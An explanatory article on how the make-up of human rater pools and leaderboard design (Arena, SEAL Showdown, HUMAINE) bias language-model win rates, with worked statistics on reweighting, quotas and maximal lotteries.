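Kirk and colleagues reduced the problem by using equal numbers of each type of conversation from each person. They also found clusters of nearly identical prompts from different kinds of people. In one, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People still rated the answers differently when the question was the same, so topics don't explain all the disagreement. But 14 people are too few to show whether religion was the reason.

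The confound also makes it hard to compare rater pools. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena data, even with the same ranking method. PRISM had more varied participants, but it also had more conversations about values and controversy and fewer about programming. Either difference could explain the lower rankings.

Whether an evaluator should remove the effect of topics depends on the purpose. Giving everyone the same prompts tests whether older people have different tastes. If the goal is to find out which model serves older people better, it makes more sense to let them ask their own questions, because a model that answers those questions badly is worse for them. Hiring older raters to judge responses to prompts that younger people wrote would miss that weakness.

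PRISM and D3CODE may understate the differences between countries because they included only people who could take part in English. Fluent English speakers on an international survey platform may have more in common with American raters than most of their compatriots do.

### When the mix of raters matters

The table, calculated with the formula from the opening example, shows how far a win rate moves when one group's share of the raters is too high.

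| Difference between the groups' win rates | Share 10 points too high | Share 20 points too high | Share 40 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 18 points | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

An error of one or two points can change the winner between two leading models, since the better model's true win rate is often between 50% and 53%. A moderately skewed rater pool is therefore a serious problem in the comparisons developers care about most. It hardly matters when one model is far ahead. For example, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. Even if one group's share of the pool were 40 points too high, the measured winner could be wrong only if the groups' win rates differed by almost 90 points.

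The mix of raters is also likely to matter most for prompts about religion, politics, identity or personal advice, where people can reasonably want different answers. It should matter less for requests such as fixing a bug or converting units, where people of all ages want a correct answer. Raters can still disagree about style on technical prompts. Magistral's popularity with younger people came mostly from ordinary conversations in which people were looking for information.

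An evaluator can check for the problem by recording raters' characteristics and calculating a separate win rate for each large group. If every group clearly prefers the same model, changing the mix of those groups can't change the winner. If they prefer different models and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the evaluator has to decide whose preferences the overall figure should represent.

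## Do public leaderboards with volunteer voters escape these biases?

Public leaderboards escape these biases only partly. They attract so many unpaid voters that a few people's tastes can't decide the result. But the voters are self-selected, and they choose the questions. Developers can also influence the ranking by testing many versions of a model in private and releasing the one that scores best.

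### How Arena works

The best-known public leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can send further messages, then votes for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know the names don't count towards the ranking, which is calculated with the Bradley–Terry model.

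After voting, people can continue the conversation with two new models, which both receive the winning answer as context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* shows that about 30% of votes in mid-2025 came from these continued conversations. Including them lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a change in the site's design can affect the ranking even if people's tastes stay the same.

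By mid-2026, Arena had collected 82 million votes and had more than 10 million visitors a month, according to *$100M in eight months*, an announcement by its chief executive, Angelopoulos. Dubois and colleagues paid 30 cents for each quick judgment in 2023, and at that price 82 million votes would cost about $25 million. Arena gives its voters free access to the models instead of paying them.

Arena makes money by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers, including some whose models it ranks, and to other businesses. By June 2026 these sales were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, although The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) notes that customers pay for what they use, so the income may not recur. Outsiders have good reason to check whether the rankings favour Arena's customers, though the sales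 alone don't show that they do.

### Who votes, and on what?

Arena largely solves the problem of small rater pools. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The votes came from about 492,000 network addresses, or fewer than four votes per address on average. The most active 1% of addresses cast 22% of the votes in the main analysis. Even with this imbalance, the pool could be equivalent to as many as 70,000 equally busy raters, compared with at most 31 for Anthropic's early pool. (An address isn't exactly a person, since colleagues can share one and a traveller can use several.)

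A large pool can still be unrepresentative. The FAQ describes the voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't give the share of each. LMArena argues that unpaid people vote out of interest, and that they include experts whom labelling firms can't hire. Both claims may well be true, but people who enjoy comparing chatbots could have different tastes from people who want help with a letter.

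LMArena has published more about the prompts. Between April and July 2025, they came in over 100 languages, and slightly more than half were in English. About 26% involved code, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics, and LMArena classed 37% as hard. These categories overlap, and a language model assigns them.

The share of coding prompts can decide a close contest. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of coding prompts and 48% of other prompts. If 26% of prompts involve code, A's overall win rate is 51.1%. If 12.5% do, it is 49.5%, and B wins. The share of coding prompts may be one reason OpenAI's models ranked lower in PRISM.

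People also decide whether to vote, and LMArena tells them there is no pressure to vote if they are unsure. If many people skip close comparisons, the remaining votes will make the better model's margin look larger than it is.

Volunteers' standards have also changed over time. Chen and colleagues found that, for a given pair of models whose versions stayed the same, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17% over the period. Votes from the same address became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. The researchers found the same trend after allowing for prompt difficulty, and they think people came to expect more as AI improved.

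This change hardly affected which answer people preferred. Among voters who picked a winner, the stronger model's share was flat from January to August 2024. But the change can still affect a win rate that counts "both are bad" as a tie. If a model wins two thirds of the decisive votes, its win rate is 60.8% when 35% of all votes are ties, but 58.3% when 50% are.

### Can two votes change the winner?

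The top position on a leaderboard can depend on very few votes, even when there are tens of thousands. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leading model. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to change it.

The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, with GPT-4-0125-preview in first place and GPT-4-1106-preview in second. The 1106 version had lost one comparison to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and another to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Removing those two comparisons moved it into first place.

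Upsets like these have an unusually large effect on Bradley–Terry scores. If a model has a predicted 95% chance of winning, a win barely raises its score, while a loss lowers it about 19 times as much (0.95 against 0.05).

This is a worst-case test and doesn't measure ordinary sampling noise. There are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from 57,477, and the researchers looked for the most damaging choice. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied, so their order was unreliable.

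The researchers repeated the test on other data, including judgments on MT-Bench's 80 questions.

| Data | Who judged | Results removed to change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Machine judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |
| MT-Bench | Machine judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
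| NBA basketball games | Nobody | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is sturdier than Arena because it uses experts and carefully written questions. But MT-Bench was also much sturdier when a machine did the judging, which suggests that the experts are not the main reason. The choice of models probably matters too. MT-Bench compared only six, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude v1, came from different companies, while Arena's top two were versions of the same model. The basketball result shows that a ranking can be fragile even without careless voters, simply because the leading competitors are close.

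### Careless and hostile votes

Arena's voters are unpaid, so they lose no money by clicking at random. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) tested how much random voting could change the rankings by replacing some of about 55,000 real Arena votes with random ones. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th and Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st. The third model tested, Llama-2-7b-chat, stayed at 21st. With 1% random votes, only the Mistral model moved, by two places.

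Random votes don't favour any particular model, so these moves mostly reflect how close the models were to their neighbours. All three were well below the top of a 64-model ranking, and together they appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how far careless voting would move a leading model with many more votes. The researchers also could not estimate how many real votes are careless.

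Hostile votes do more damage because they all push in the same direction. When 10% of the votes in the simulation deliberately favoured one of the three models, that model rose by at least four places. Huang and colleagues cite another study in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million changed the top of the ranking. Arena tries to prevent manipulation with bot detection, limits on votes from each address and checks for unusual voting patterns.

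Bad votes are hard to filter out afterwards because an unusual vote may be sincere. When Zhao and colleagues asked four committed students to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve education, agreement among the students was very low. The researchers suggest checking whether each voter's overall ranking of the models looks sensible, since people tend to agree more on rankings than on single answers. This could work for frequent voters, but three or four votes from one address are far too little evidence.

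### Private testing and Llama 4

The most serious criticism of Arena concerns the developers, not the voters. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased models on the site under code names and published only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 such models from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared less often than its rivals.

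Publishing only the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, because the highest score is usually partly luck. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

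Arena replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated it with a simulation, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depended on the researchers' assumption about how much the versions would differ. Arena estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

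Arena's estimate is plausible. Near a 50% win rate, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about six points. If a company tested 27 equally good models, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average with 3,000 votes per model, and about 22 points too high with 1,000. The 22-point error is as large as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in March 2026, and three times the gap between the top two models that November.

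Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that testing 27 related versions of a model may give a company only as many chances at a lucky score as testing 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the versions' errors are. They mainly studied a leaderboard where every model answers the same questions, so related models tend to get lucky on the same ones. On Arena, each version gets its own prompts and voters, so one version's luck should depend less on another's.

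Arena also argues that the error disappears as new people vote on the released model. The error does shrink, but slowly if the old votes still count. Combining 3,000 lucky votes with 3,000 new ones would only halve it.

Fresh votes can't remove a real difference between versions, and Arena sees no reason why they should, because it thinks helping companies find the version people like best is good. But Arena's voters choose that version, and the company's customers may have different tastes. A company that can test 27 versions also has more chances to suit Arena's voters than one that tests a single version.

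The model on a leaderboard may also differ from the one the public gets. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to voters, but released a different version to the public. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes LMArena's response that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. LMArena added the public version to the site and promised to change its rules.

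### Unequal exposure

Arena doesn't show all models equally often. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues found that the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while those from Reka, a smaller company, never appeared in more than 3.3%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 30% combined.

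LMArena says it shows new models more often to get results quickly, and top models more often because visitors want to use them. Appearing more often makes a model's score more precise but doesn't necessarily raise it, because the Bradley–Terry model accounts for each opponent's strength. Appearing more often also gives the developer more of the visitors' prompts, which it can use in training.

Singh and colleagues tested the value of this data by varying its share of the training mixture. When they increased the share from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a machine judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site. It still suggests that a model can get better at the kinds of question Arena's visitors ask, and the researchers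 found little improvement on other tasks.

They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. If a model disappears while visitors' prompts change, its score is based on different questions than the ones newer models answer, which makes comparisons between old and new models less reliable.

### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena promised to label a model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived after release if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rule covered every model that a developer had tested anonymously before release but no longer specified a number of votes.

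The 2026 rules also address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. It also publishes a list of retired models and says it reweights the results so that unequal exposure doesn't bias the scores.

Singh and colleagues' two main recommendations were to publish the score of every version tested and to cap the number of private versions each developer can test at once, for example at three. Arena has adopted neither. Its latest rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions as capacity allows, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. The public therefore can't tell whether a high score was a company's first attempt or its best of 27. Willison made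 a similar objection to Arena's first response in 2025, arguing that hidden scores reward companies for gaming the ranking.

### A leaderboard with registered users

Scale AI, which supplied some of InstructGPT's raters, launched a rival leaderboard called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Its voters are registered contributors to Scale's projects, who get free use of leading models in a chat application. The application occasionally offers them a comparison between the model they are using and another, with both names hidden. They can decline before seeing the answers.

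Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) says the company verifies users and limits each person to one account, which makes it harder to vote under several identities. It also reports that votes were spread fairly evenly, with about 60% of users having voted three times or fewer and people with fewer than 20 votes casting 95% of the total.

Scale can also describe its users because they are registered. About 32% were in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. The median age was 31, only 7.4% were 55 or over, and nearly nine in ten had been to university. About 12% of prompts involved code, less than half of Arena's share, though the two companies classify prompts differently.

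A developer can use these figures to estimate how far the result might be wrong for its own users. Suppose 30% of its users are 55 or over, and people of that age prefer a model 15 points less often than younger people. The share of Showdown voters in that age group is 22.6 percentage points lower, so the model's win rate would be about 3.4 points too high for this developer. Nobody can do this calculation for anonymous votes without first finding out who cast them.

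Scale can also compare groups of voters directly. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, used about 108,000 Showdown comparisons to test whether people in different professions prefer different models. Their test statistic was 393, when it would average 209 if profession made no difference. It fell to 305 when they allowed for prompt topic, so differences in what the professions ask about seem to explain roughly half of the effect. On coding prompts, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other people did.

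With this many comparisons, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the test doesn't show that profession often changes the winner. Showdown's voters are also self-selected people who work on AI projects for Scale. Registration shows that they are younger and better educated than the general public, but it doesn't remove this skew.

Style is another source of bias that registration can't remove. An answer on Showdown won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Scale therefore adjusts its scores for length, formatting and loading time. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before these adjustments and fourth after. The adjusted ranking is better for judging content, but it may underrate a model whose longer answers are more useful.

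Scale doesn't release the votes behind its Showdown ranking, partly to stop developers from tailoring their models to the test. This protects Showdown from one of the problems that Singh and colleagues found on Arena, but also prevents independent researchers from checking the ranking. Arena publishes some of its votes, which let Huang, Zhao, Chen and their colleagues find the weaknesses in its data.

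## Can a skewed rater pool be corrected?

Evaluators can correct part of the skew if they know who the raters are. They can recruit raters to match each group's share of the target population, or reweight the judgments afterwards to match those shares. Evaluators first have to choose the target population, and neither method corrects for differences that nobody recorded.

### Whose preferences should count?

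Evaluators must choose the target population themselves, because no statistical method can determine it, and their choice can change which model wins. In the earlier example, people under 35 prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, while older people prefer model A 42% of the time. Suppose under-35s make up 30% of all adults and 40% of the models' users, but write 60% of the messages. Model A's win rate is then 47.4% among adults and 49.2% among users, but 52.8% if every message counts equally.

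Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the problem of standing. He writes about AI systems that follow society's ethical views, but the same problem arises for win rates. Designers have to settle standing at the start, because even a vote on it would require someone to have already decided who votes. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

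Baum also shows why users may be too narrow a group. A self-driving car that learns only from its passengers may drive fast, which saves them time but pollutes everyone else's air. A chatbot's answers can likewise affect people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose rejection letter was written with its help.

Developers can't ask everyone an AI system affects, so in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest three ways to choose a smaller group from among them. Developers could select a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. The affected people could elect representatives, or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children would need someone to speak for them.

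Others doubt that a representative group would give the right answer. *Position* (2026) points out that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" actually follows whichever preferences the developer could afford to sample. Better sampling would address only the second objection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether combined preferences are the right target at all.

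The main alternative is to defer to experts. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025; a different Baum) compares the two approaches. People may know best what is good for them, and giving them a say may prevent developers from imposing their own values. Condorcet's jury theorem also supports using large groups. If each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. But real voters rarely meet these conditions. For example, if raters tend to miss false statements, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to miss those statements too.

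Steingrüber and Baum suggest that neither approach may be enough alone. For win rates, it would make sense to have experts check accuracy and users judge tone and usefulness.

The right target population also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A company choosing a model for its customers should use ratings that represent those customers. Anyone who claims that "the public" prefers a model needs a sample of the public. On questions of safety, there is a stronger case for including people who don't use the model but may be harmed by its mistakes.

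### Recruiting by quota

A quota is a fixed number of places for each group of raters. If 40% of users are under 35, an evaluator who wants 1,000 raters accepts 400 younger people and 600 older ones, and turns away further applicants once a group is full.

According to the *HUMAINE* announcement, Prolific aimed for about 1,000 participants in each of its 22 groups, whatever the group's real size. Equal quotas give small groups enough raters for separate results, but the overall ranking then needs reweighting to match the population.

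Quotas balance only the characteristics they cover. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Pew Research Center, 2018), Mercer, Lau and Kennedy compared online survey volunteers' answers to 24 questions with results from high-quality government surveys. Three companies supplied over 30,000 interviews with American volunteers in 2016 and filled the same demographic quotas. The volunteers' answers were still off by an average of 8.4 percentage points.

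### Reweighting and its cost

An evaluator can also correct the proportions after collecting the judgments, which is called post-stratification:

corrected win rate = sum over all groups of (share of target population × group's win rate)

In the example, 800 judgments come from people under 35 and 200 from older people, so A's raw win rate is 56.4%. If 40% of users are under 35, the corrected win rate is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 42%, or 49.2%.

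This is the same as giving each judgment a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. A younger person's judgment gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and an older person's gets 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The result now depends heavily on 200 people, so it is less precise. If each judgment comes from a different person, then:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

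Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²), or 500. That is half the original 1,000, so the 95% range widens from ±3.1 points to ±4.4. A looked like a clear winner before reweighting, but its win rate could now be anywhere from about 45% to 54%, so the evaluator can't tell which model users prefer.

The table shows the cost of correcting different pools of 1,000 raters to the same population.

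| Under 35 / older | Weight of a younger rater | Weight of an older rater | Effective sample size | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 600 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 600 / 400 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 857 | ±3.3 points |
| 800 / 200 | 0.5 | 3 | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 950 / 50 | 0.42 | 12 | 136 | ±8.4 points |

Quotas are therefore better when the evaluator can plan ahead. A balanced pool of 200 younger and 300 older raters would be as precise as the skewed pool of 800 and 200, for half the pay. The evaluation loses further precision if each rater judges many items.

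Reweighting helps only if the groups have different preferences. If younger and older people both preferred A 56% of the time, reweighting by age would add random error without correcting any bias.

### How HUMAINE reweights its results

Simple post-stratification becomes impractical when it has to adjust for several characteristics at once. HUMAINE's age, ethnic and political groups form 36 combinations in the United States alone, and some contain few raters. Petrova and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of each characteristic separately.

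Their method gives each language model a general skill, which describes how well it does across all raters. It then adds or subtracts an adjustment for the rater's age, another for ethnicity and another for politics. When someone compares A with B, A's advantage is:

advantage = (A's skill − B's skill) + (1/√3) × (sum of A's adjustments − sum of B's adjustments)

Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one. The advantage then determines the chance of each result, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties:

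P(A wins) = e^advantage / (e^advantage + e^(−advantage) + t)

P(tie) = t / (e^advantage + e^(−advantage) + t)

t is larger for questions on which raters often see no difference, such as which model is more trustworthy. Suppose A's general skill is 0.1 higher than B's and t is 0.22, which produces about 10% ties. A's expected win rate is then about 60% with a rater whose adjustments favour A by a total of 0.2, and about 49% with a rater whose adjustments favour B by the same amount.

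The method estimates all the skills and adjustments together, starting from the assumption that a typical adjustment changes a win rate by only about two percentage points. If age groups differ clearly across many language models, the method allows larger age adjustments for every model. If the data show no clear pattern, the adjustments stay close to zero.

This protects small groups' rankings from flukes, so ten unusual raters can't push a model to the top of their group's ranking. But if a small group does have unusual tastes, the method will make it look more like everyone else than it is.

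The last step applies the population shares:

population skill = general skill + (1/√3) × (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment)

Each average weights each group by its share of the population. For example, suppose a model's adjustments are +0.2 for the youngest age bracket (25% of adults), 0 for the middle one (35%) and −0.2 for the oldest (40%). Its average age adjustment is −0.03.

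Petrova and colleagues use the population skills to calculate how many points each model would earn against all the others, with half a point for a tie. They repeat this for many plausible sets of skills and adjustments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first in 95.6% of them.

The formula assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up, so that being over 55 changes a person's taste by the same amount whether they vote Labour or Conservative. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption on tie rates. Depending on the country and the pair of characteristics, effects specific to a combination explained 7% to 50% of the variation between groups, although some of that was probably chance. They still left combinations out of the formula, partly because dividing people by all three characteristics at once left a median of only 105 observations per group.

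Petrova and colleagues say they weight all three characteristics by census data, but Mercer and colleagues note that no US government survey measures party affiliation. The political shares for the US must therefore come from another source, and errors in them would carry over into the ranking.

### What weights leave out

HUMAINE doesn't adjust for gender, education or income, which Petrova and colleagues list as a limitation. They included only Britain and the United States because of their budget and the availability of census data. A census describes a country's residents, so a company that wants to know its own customers' preferences needs data on those customers' ages and other characteristics instead.

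People who join online panels may also differ from other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics. In the Pew study, even the best weighting only reduced the average error from 8.4 points to about 6. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people improved accuracy by 0.2 points.

The choice of characteristics mattered more than the statistical method. Adding political characteristics such as party and voter registration to the demographic ones removed another 1.4 points of error on average, while complicated methods never removed more than 0.3 points beyond the simplest one. The political characteristics helped most on questions about political engagement, where the unweighted error was 22.3 points. Demographic weights reduced it to 19.4, and adding the political characteristics reduced it to 10.6.

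These were surveys of American life and opinion, so the figures don't show how large the error would be in a comparison of chatbots. The study also didn't test methods like HUMAINE's, which can handle more characteristics at once. But it suggests that evaluators should weight by characteristics closely related to the subject.

For chatbots, experience with AI is an obvious trait to correct for. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites earlier evidence that Prolific participants know more about technology than the general public. Its own participants were unusually familiar with AI, and the researchers suspect this was partly because their invitation was titled "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes". An evaluator could use a neutral title, ask raters how often they use chatbots, and weight their ratings so that chatbot use in the sample matches the target population.

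Without this information, reweighting by age can make a result depend more on raters who are unusual for their age group. Suppose all 200 older raters use chatbots daily, but half of the older users in the target population rarely do, and these infrequent users prefer A only 34% of the time. Older users overall then prefer A 38% of the time, so A's true win rate is 46.8% and the corrected figure of 49.2% is too high. Reweighting has also raised the older raters' share of the result from 20% to 60%. The concern is realistic for other groups too. In a separate comparison of online samples, Pew Research Center found large errors for Hispanic adults and people aged 18 to 29 in volunteer samples.

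### Reporting results by group

Even a perfectly weighted average can conceal a group's preference for another model. In the example, B wins among users by 50.8% to 49.2%, but people under 35 clearly prefer A. Giving everyone B would meet 50.8% of users' preferences on average, while giving each age group its favourite would meet 58.8%.

Using the PRISM data, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly argues that training one model on everybody's combined preferences serves some users better than others and may erase minority views. It suggests that developers could adapt answers to different users instead.

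An evaluator's simplest remedy is to publish each group's win rate next to the overall figure. HUMAINE's leaderboard shows the groups with which each model does best and worst. It also gives each model a consistency score from 0 to 100, where 100 means that its results vary least between groups. But a high score isn't necessarily good, because a model that every group dislikes equally would also get one.

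Measuring win rates separately for each group is expensive because it takes more judgments. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,050 judgments, so detecting it in each of three age groups takes about 3,150. Testing many groups also produces false positives. An evaluator who tests 22 groups at the 5% level should expect about one significant difference even if all the groups have the same tastes, and a company could advertise the result from whichever group happens to favour its model. Choosing the groups and tests in advance makes such selective reporting harder.

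Age groups are averages too, so where possible it is better to let people choose a model for themselves.

### Maximal lotteries

With three or more models, evaluators also must choose how to combine the comparisons, and different methods can produce different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, who could equally be raters ranking three models, X, Y and Z.

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
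|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. Whichever model the evaluator picks, a majority prefers another one.

The Bradley–Terry model puts Z first. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that, with enough evenly spread data, Bradley–Terry ranks options by their average win rate against the other options. Z's average is 54%, Y's is 52% and X's is 43%. Ranking this way tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate. Conitzer and colleagues show that two other voting methods produce different winners. X wins if the model with the fewest first choices is eliminated, and Y wins if the narrowest majority, X's win over Y, is ignored.

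A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank. The probabilities are chosen so that a model drawn with them wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. In this example, they are 27% for X, 64% for Y and 9% for Z. Y gets the largest share because its only defeat was by a single vote.

Lotteries also prevent developers from changing the result by adding near-copies of a model. If someone enters an identical copy of Z, Y's average win rate rises to 54% while Z's falls to 53%, so Z loses first place in the Bradley–Terry ranking. In the maximal lottery, Z and its copy share Z's 9% probability.

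Khalaf and colleagues argued in February 2026 that ordinary maximal lotteries are too sensitive to the mix of raters. In one of their examples, English-speaking raters prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish-speaking raters agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, by 80% to 20%. If 51% of raters speak English, the lottery always picks model 1, but if 49% do, it picks models 1 and 3 about half the time each.

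An ordinary lottery also gives minorities little influence. If one model beats every other, even narrowly, the lottery selects it with 100% probability. In the two-group example, that model would be B, and the younger users' preference would not affect the result.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose "robust lotteries", whose probabilities give the worst-served group the best possible result. In the example, the lottery would use A 56% of the time and B 44% of the time. If the developer always used B, the win rate against A among younger people would be 40%. With the lottery, the win rate against either model would be at least about 46% in both age groups.

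They tested the idea on 37,109 Arena votes for 23 models, grouped by prompt language (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). The ordinary lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the most cautious robust lottery divided it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes set aside for testing, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served group and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. They found the same pattern in HUMAINE data when they grouped people by ethnicity.

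The evidence about particular languages is again thin, with only about ten votes on Chinese prompts for each possible pair of models. The test on separate votes suggests the results are more than noise, but the exact probabilities could change a lot with new data.

With robust lotteries, the evaluator still decides whose preferences count by choosing the groups and how much protection each one gets. At the most cautious setting, the Chinese prompts, with 7% of the votes, could influence the result as much as the English prompts, with 71%.

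Few developers would want to give users a random model, and a developer that knows which model a group prefers can offer the group that model directly. Robust lotteries are more useful for drawing up a shortlist of models that together suit different groups, and Khalaf and colleagues show that the calculation can include a limit on cost. A company that can afford to offer only one model still needs an ordinary win rate.

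### What evaluators should disclose about their raters

Readers can judge whether a rater pool suits their purpose only if the evaluator publishes enough about it. The most useful details are:

- the target population, and the source of any figures about its make-up;
- where the raters came from, what the invitation said, how much they earned and what screening or training they had;
- the number of raters, how unevenly they shared the work, and how many the evaluator removed and why;
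- the raters' main characteristics next to those of the target population, including their experience with AI;
- who wrote the prompts, since groups may ask about different things;
- the win rate before and after reweighting, with the largest weight and the effective sample size;
- the win rate and number of judgments for each large group.

Petrova and colleagues disclose much of this for HUMAINE, including pay, recruitment and the number of people removed. But Cohere's description of Command A's raters leaves out too much for a customer to reweight the result.

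Evaluators should also release the individual judgments where they can, with an anonymous code for each rater. A company could then replace the census shares with those of its own customers and calculate a new win rate without hiring new raters. Rare combinations of detailed personal characteristics could identify raters, but broad categories such as "under 35" are enough for most reweighting.
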